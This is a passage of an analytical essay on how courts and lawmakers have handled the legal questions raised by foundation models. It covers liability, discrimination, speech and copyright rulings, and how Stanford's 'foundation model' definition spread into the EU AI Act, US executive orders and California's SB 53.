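Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. Foreseeability matters in much of the law on accidental harm, and emergence complicates it because a provider might say that it could not have predicted a particular behaviour. The alleged earlier incidents would weaken that defence, if California can prove them. But a win for the state would show only what a provider owes outsiders while it tests a model, not who pays when a developer's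 product fails because of a provider's model.

### Discrimination and government use

The co-authors expected people to bring civil rights claims when adapted models affect hiring, housing or credit. They describe models whose decisions "correlate with" race or gender, but oddly they mention only disparate treatment, which usually means intentional discrimination. Such models are the standard case of disparate impact. The legality section never uses that term, which Guha remembers from the lecture slide.

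In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants claim that Workday's screening software discriminated against them. A federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that the claims could proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers who used it. In May 2025 the judge let the age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of a large group of applicants over 40. These are early rulings, and they don't depend on whether the software contains a foundation model, but they suggest that a software supplier can sometimes be liable, not just its customers. An executive order in April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, though private plaintiffs can still sue.

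The co-authors also warned of a conflict within civil rights law. To make a model fairer, a developer may need to take race or gender into account, and courts may treat that as discrimination too. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions made this worry more serious, although the case did not concern software.

When a government agency uses a model, people may claim that the agency denied them due process, meaning a fair procedure before the state takes away their liberty or property. A footnote in the legality section gives the example of the right to cross-examine hostile witnesses, and it is hard to see how anyone would cross-examine a model. The clearest federal response so far is an April 2025 memo in which the White House budget office told agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, keep humans in charge of it, and give people affected by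 its decisions a way to appeal. The memo replaced one from the previous administration, and a later administration could withdraw it, so it is a weaker safeguard than a court ruling.

### Speech, labels and ownership

The First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, could shield a model's output from some lawsuits and regulation. The co-authors asked whether "AI speech" has any protection of its own or counts as the speech of the human programmer. The judge in *Garcia* was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output is speech. The case later settled, so she never had to revisit the question.

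They also discussed rules requiring companies to disclose when content is machine-generated, and noted that these might raise free speech problems of their own. They presented such rules as a possibility, though in 2019 California had banned undisclosed bots that mislead people in order to sell something or influence a vote. A 2024 California law goes further and requires large providers to build hidden markers into the images, video and audio their systems generate. But in October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of another California law, on election deepfakes, including its requirement to label satire.

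The question of who owns a model's output has the clearest answer. The co-authors wrote that copyright law did not recognise computer programs as authors, and a federal appeals court in Washington confirmed this in March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler had tried to register a picture with his AI system as the only author, and the court held that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The ruling still allows copyright in work that people make using AI as a tool, but the court did not decide how much they must contribute. The Copyright Office said in January 2025 that writing a prompt is generally not enough.

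### The answers side by side

| Question | Position in 2021 | Later rulings and laws |
|---|---|---|
| Does scraping break the anti-hacking law? | Courts in conflict | Probably not for public pages (2022), but contract claims remain |
| Is training fair use? | Untested for foundation models | Yes in two trial rulings on their facts (2025); no in *Ross*, which was not about generative AI (2026) |
| Must providers remove personal data from models? | Unclear | California's law recognises personal information inside AI systems (2024), but sets no method |
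| Who is liable for harm? | Open among user, developer and provider | Component-maker claim allowed to proceed (2025), then settled; California's suit pending |
| Can a supplier face discrimination claims? | Unclear | Yes, as the employer's agent, in an early ruling (2024) |
| What must agencies do? | Due process claims expected | Federal memo requires testing and appeals for high-impact uses (2025) |
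| Is output protected speech? | Unclear | One judge declined to say so at an early stage (2025) |
| Can the law require labels? | Possible, with free speech objections | California requires hidden markers (2024 law); a judge blocked a label for satire (2024) |
| Who owns the output? | Not the program; creator or user might | A human author is necessary (2025); how much that person must do is unsettled |

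### What the legality section left out

The co-authors admit that their analysis "only skims the surface", and it could hardly do more in under three pages. They chose their questions well, because nearly all have since led to a lawsuit or a new rule. They make some small mistakes, such as getting the name of California's privacy act wrong and writing that the European Union's privacy law protects "E.U. citizens", when it protects people in the EU whatever their nationality.

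The omissions of Section 230 and defamation matter more, because the co-authors ask whether model creators could be liable for generated content, and these are two of the first places a lawyer would look for an answer. Section 230, a 1996 law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. A provider might try to use it when a model repeats something harmful from its training data, but the defence is doubtful if the model generated the words itself. In the defamation case *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the claim.

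The legality section also covers less than Bommasani and colleagues claim in the report's overview. They write that new laws and regulation will be necessary, and that the section describes how legal standards must change because foundation models are intermediaries rather than finished products. The section proposes no regulation and contains little about intermediaries beyond the sentence about users, providers and developers. So far judges have mostly applied existing standards. The component-maker theory in *Garcia* and the agency theory in *Workday* are both much older than foundation models, and the co-authors could have used either to start on the question of intermediaries.

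## How far did the report shape early debate on governing foundation models?

The report most clearly influenced lawmakers' vocabulary. Between 2023 and 2025 the European Parliament, the White House and the California legislature used the term "foundation model" in legal texts, with definitions that resemble Stanford's. Later laws also distinguish the provider of a model from the developers who build on it, as the report does, but lawmakers could have found that distinction elsewhere. It is harder to show that the two sections Guha helped write had any effect on policy.

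### The argument over the name

The term "foundation model" first met resistance from other AI researchers. At the Stanford centre's 2021 workshop, Jitendra Malik, who studies computer vision at Berkeley, called the models "castles in the air".

In *Response on "Foundation Models"*, Malik (2021) had no objection to training large general models and then fine-tuning them. His own group had done something similar in 2014 to detect objects in images. He questioned the idea that language models could be a template for all AI research, though he thought this claim might be stronger than the report intended. In his view, intelligence depends on perceiving and acting in a physical world, and a model trained only on text lacks that grounding. He also thought that AI researchers put too much into whichever approach is currently winning. He wrote that it made sense for large companies to invest in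 language models, but that universities should try many different ideas.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis were harsher. In *Has AI found a new Foundation?* (2021), they argued that a foundation has to be reliable. The developer of a word processor can count on the operating system to save a file every time, they wrote, but nobody could count on GPT-3 like that. In one of their tests, a thirsty person with a cold accidentally pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die. They also cited the linguist Allyson Ettinger's finding that BERT completed both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a" with "bird".

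Marcus and Davis accused the report of "magical thinking" because it assumed that somebody would solve these problems without explaining how. They quoted the law section's forecast that legal briefing and reasoning would become possible. Their criticism was fair, since the section doesn't explain how models would get there, but the forecast has held up better than their doubts about it. They also wrote that foundation models were bad at arithmetic and had no natural way to use a database, so that even converting 1,256 Indian rupees into Danish kroner was a problem. Today's chatbots can look up the exchange rate and do the calculation. Their complaint about reliability has held up better, as lawyers have filed court documents citing cases that chatbots invented.

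Bommasani and Liang replied in October 2021. They agreed with Malik that grounding matters, but pointed out that foundation models can learn from more than text. CLIP learned from images paired with text, and MERLOT from YouTube videos with transcribed speech. PIGLeT joined a language model to a model of how physical objects behave. These examples are a good answer to the charge that such models learn only from words, but a weaker one to Malik's point about acting in the world, since CLIP and MERLOT learned without acting in it.

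The Stanford researchers said they chose the name "foundation model" after several weeks of debate and a tournament in which everyone at the centre had a say. Other candidates included "platform model", "polymodel" and "pluripotent model". They chose "foundation" because builders lay a foundation first and it is of little use until they build on it. They avoided "foundational" because they thought it suggested that the models supply fundamental principles, and they denied that the models were the foundation of AI. They added that a foundation can be shaky, and that existing foundation models were.

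That explanation is reasonable, but few people who hear the term will notice the difference between "foundation" and "foundational". Marcus and Davis quote the researcher Mark Riedl, who called the name a brilliant PR stunt because it made the models sound like an inevitable part of AI's future.

Bommasani and Liang also conceded that a new name might weaken or even erase earlier criticism of large language models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues had published their "stochastic parrots" paper on the dangers of such models five months before the report came out. Bommasani and Liang replied that the new name makes this criticism more serious, because a flaw in a foundation affects everything built on it. That is true only if people who adopt the term also read the older criticism, and a legislator who needs a definition can copy one sentence without reading further.

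### What lawmakers did with the definition

On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its amendments to the EU's planned AI Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023). The amendments defined "foundation model", and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) quotes the definition. That October, President Biden's order on AI, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), defined a "dual-use foundation model". The wording below for the final AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful models, comes from *Lineage Entries*, a comparison of legal definitions by Lenhart, Adams and colleagues.

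| Text | Training | Range of uses | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, first version (2021) | "broad data at scale" | "a wide range of downstream tasks" | None |
| Stanford, revised version | "broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" | "a wide range of downstream tasks" | None |
| European Parliament (2023) | "broad data at scale" | "a wide range of distinctive tasks" | "designed for generality of output" |
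| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | "broad data; generally uses self-supervision" | "a wide range of contexts" | At least tens of billions of parameters; poses a serious security risk |
| Final AI Act (2024) | "a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale", as an example | "a wide range of distinct tasks" | "significant generality"; others can build it into their systems |
| SB 53 (2025) | "a broad data set" | "a wide range of distinctive tasks" | "designed for generality of output" |

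Small differences in wording help trace the borrowing. The Parliament's "broad data at scale" matches the first version of Stanford's report, while the executive order's "generally uses self-supervision" matches the revised version. Both phrases are unusual enough in legislation that coincidence is unlikely.

California's definition seems to have come from Stanford's by way of the European Parliament's. In the comparison's entry on SB 53, Miranda Bogen writes that the definition draws on the Stanford paper and that debate over the AI Act probably influenced the changes. SB 53 follows the Parliament's wording more closely than that suggests. It repeats "designed for generality of output" and even the slightly odd "distinctive tasks", where most people would write "distinct". Neither phrase is in Stanford's definition. The EU had already dropped the Parliament's wording from the final Act when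 California enacted it.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority also used the term "foundation model" in a 2023 review of competition in the industry. It described the models similarly, as systems that learn from vast amounts of data and that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks.

The final AI Act uses "general-purpose AI model" instead of "foundation model". Bommasani and colleagues had considered "general-purpose model" in 2021 but rejected it because it doesn't convey that the models are unfinished and need adaptation. The Act's definition doesn't mention adaptation either. A model qualifies if it can competently perform many tasks and others can integrate it into their own systems. By 2023 anyone could use a model by typing a question, so it was less obvious that the models were unfinished.

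The Stanford centre takes a more generous view of its influence. Bommasani, Hau and colleagues write in *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024) that the Act's final definition closely aligns with the 2021 one. But the phrase "self-supervision at scale" survives only as an example of how a provider might train such a model, and the main test has changed from whether people can adapt a model to how well it performs.

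Regulators have also targeted a much narrower class of models. BERT, the first example in Stanford's definition, has a few hundred million parameters at most, far too few for Biden's order to cover it. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines normally require that a model can generate language, images or video and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, and BERT again falls well short. SB 53 defines "foundation model" broadly, but most of its duties apply only to "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

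These thresholds are convenient because a company knows how much computing power it used. But they don't measure how many products depend on the same model, which was Bommasani and colleagues' worry about homogenization. A fairly small model used in thousands of products could spread a defect further than a huge one with few users.

Federal policy now uses the term "foundation model" less. The NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, reused the executive order's definition in its own report. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, and a 2026 order on advanced AI refers to "covered frontier models", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

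### Providers and the developers who build on them

Bommasani and colleagues wanted providers to test their models on a range of likely uses and document the results, because other companies may adapt a model for purposes its provider never foresaw. They compared this to the data sheets that come with metals and plastics, which manufacturers can turn into many things.

The AI Act similarly requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and give the relevant parts to companies that build the model into their own systems, though the rules are lighter for many open-source models. Bommasani, Hau and colleagues count 25 requirements for such models, most of them duties to disclose information to governments or to these companies. The Parliament had given the same reason as the report for regulating the models themselves. In a passage that the law firm Fieldfisher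 quotes, it noted that others can reuse each foundation model in "countless" further systems.

This similarity is weaker evidence of influence than the shared definitions. Product law has long had rules for both parts suppliers and the manufacturers that buy from them, so a legislator could reach the same arrangement without reading the report.

Even with this distinction, the AI Act has not fully settled who owes which duties, much as the legality section left liability open. Under the Act, someone who puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use can become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that follow. Lenhart and colleagues give the example, taken from a 2025 paper by Boine and Rolnick, of a schoolteacher who uses a language model to evaluate students. It isn't clear whether the teacher or the school would then have to do the risk management and paperwork that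 the Act requires of a provider. Making the model's provider responsible instead is also difficult, because no provider can predict every setting where people will use its model.

### ChatGPT and the Stanford centre's later work

OpenAI released ChatGPT 15 months after the report came out, and the Parliament voted on its definition less than seven months later. The European Commission had written the original AI Act around each system's intended purpose. ChatGPT had no single purpose, and Lenhart writes that EU policymakers suddenly had to fit such tools into a law designed for narrow ones.

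ChatGPT can't be the whole explanation. The Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, agreed its own position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. That position already included rules for "general purpose AI systems", which the governments had been discussing for about a year. So Europe was moving towards regulating such systems before ChatGPT made the subject urgent, and under a name Stanford had rejected. The report's contribution was probably to give the Parliament a definition when it wanted to regulate the underlying models as well.

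The centre began lobbying seriously after the Parliament had chosen its wording. The day after the June vote, it published an assessment of how well the major providers met the Parliament's proposed rules, and it worked extensively with EU legislators over the following months. In December 2023 it proposed stricter rules for the models with the greatest effect on the market. The final Act also has two tiers, but the Commission had favoured tiers too, and the Act's default threshold is computing power, with effect on the market only an alternative test. Stanford had also wanted companies to disclose more to the public, but the Act requires only one public disclosure specific to these models, a summary of the training data.

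In a June 2023 submission to the NTIA, Stanford HAI (2023) cited the report and made proposals that the report had not worked out in detail, including public funding to monitor the supply chain of foundation models and to evaluate the models. Submissions like this are more likely to lead to particular policies than a 200-page survey is.

### Traces of the two law sections

A citation of the report doesn't show that anyone used its legal sections. For example, *FAQs on Foundation Models and Generative AI* (2023), by NAIAC, a committee that advises the US president, cites the report as a whole in a footnote. The committee also wasn't entirely independent of the report, because one of its members, Daniel Ho, worked on both legal sections.

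The legality section's influence shows directly in CS324, a 2022 Stanford course on large language models that Liang taught with two of his co-authors on the report. The course's law lecture lists the section first in its further reading and covers many of the same topics, including terms of service, fair use, the Illinois and California privacy laws, and rules that require bots to identify themselves. "There is no Large Language Model Act", according to the notes, so students had to work out how existing law might apply.

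The lecture improves on the legality section in one respect, by illustrating market harm, which that section barely touched and which later divided the judges in San Francisco. In its example, a writer's three books go into a model's training data, and the model then generates a fourth. The lecture ends with the question of whether to regulate language models themselves or the applications that use them, the choice the EU faced a year later.

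The most visible early reaction to the law section came from Marcus and Davis, who quoted it to disagree with it. Peter Henderson's work on fair use developed the legality section's copyright paragraph much further, but he had helped write that paragraph. None of this shows that either section influenced a law. Influence on the EU's AI Act would be surprising, since both sections concentrate on the United States and the legality section mentions EU law only briefly, for its effect on American companies.

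### Guha's later work on regulation

Guha returned to several subjects from the two sections in later papers. With Henderson and the law professor Diego Zambrano, he published *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (2022), about the software lawyers use to sort documents before a trial. They catalogued how mistakes or deliberate abuse can make it go wrong, and concluded that good review procedures can prevent the abuse. He and Michelle Mello wrote about whether using ChatGPT increases doctors' risk of a malpractice suit, which is the liability question from the user's side.

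In another project, Guha, Zambrano and two colleagues studied who enforces the law. They searched the laws of all 50 states and found more than 3,500 provisions that, like the Illinois biometric law, let private parties sue. A state that wants to regulate AI can therefore use private lawsuits, a familiar method that doesn't depend on a new agency.

Guha's main work on regulating AI is *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), written with ten co-authors, including Bommasani, Liang and Ho. "Alignment" usually means making an AI system do what people want. The article applies the word to regulation, which can also fail to do what people want. According to the abstract on Guha's *publications* page, computer scientists propose things that may be illegal, while lawyers propose things that may be technically impossible.

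The article assesses four popular proposals:

- Disclosure: companies must reveal information about their models.
- Registration: companies must tell the government which models they have.
- Licensing: companies need permission before they build or release a model.
- Auditing: somebody checks a model or the company's claims about it.

Guha and his co-authors argue that such proposals often don't match the harm they are meant to prevent. Licensing very large models, for instance, would do nothing about a small tenant-screening program that unfairly rejects people. They also suggest that changing other laws may sometimes work better than regulating AI, and in this example the obvious candidate is housing law.

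The aims of regulation can also conflict. An auditor who wants to check a model for racial bias needs to know people's race, but a privacy rule may stop the company from collecting it. The legality section had identified one such conflict, between making a model fairer and obeying discrimination law. The 2024 article treats these conflicts as a general problem and argues that no rule can deliver safety, accuracy, privacy and freedom from bias all at once. More of these trade-offs become visible as a proposal becomes more concrete.

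There are also practical questions that the 2021 section did not cover. Somebody in government has to enforce the rules and keep their scope from growing out of control. Auditors need a standard to apply, and experts have not agreed on how to measure qualities such as trustworthiness. The article warns against rushing into heavy regulation before dealing with these problems, though it still recommends ways for the federal government to do better.

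Lawmakers have so far mostly chosen disclosure. Most of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models concern disclosure, and an analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" focused on transparency. The 2026 federal order on frontier models stops short of formal licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service. These choices are consistent with the article's caution, but companies also lobbied against stricter rules, and disclosure is usually the easiest measure to agree on.

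Guha may have had more influence through a narrower idea, adverse event reporting. Drug regulators collect reports of harm after a medicine goes on sale, and a similar system could cover AI models after their release. The Stanford centre's December 2023 proposal for the AI Act, which drew partly on an early version of the article, recommended accepting such reports from users and other outsiders, and giving independent auditors access to models. The EU adopted neither idea for its highest-risk models, although providers must report serious incidents themselves.

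California went further with SB 53, which requires the state's emergency services office to set up a way for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents. The law follows the recommendations of a state working group that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead and whose report Bommasani helped write. Both are co-authors of Guha's article. Columbia Law School calls Guha's early writing on adverse event reporting "influential in contemporary AI policy". That is plausible in California, though he shares the credit with his co-authors and with the federal advisory committee Ho sat on, which had also recommended such reporting.
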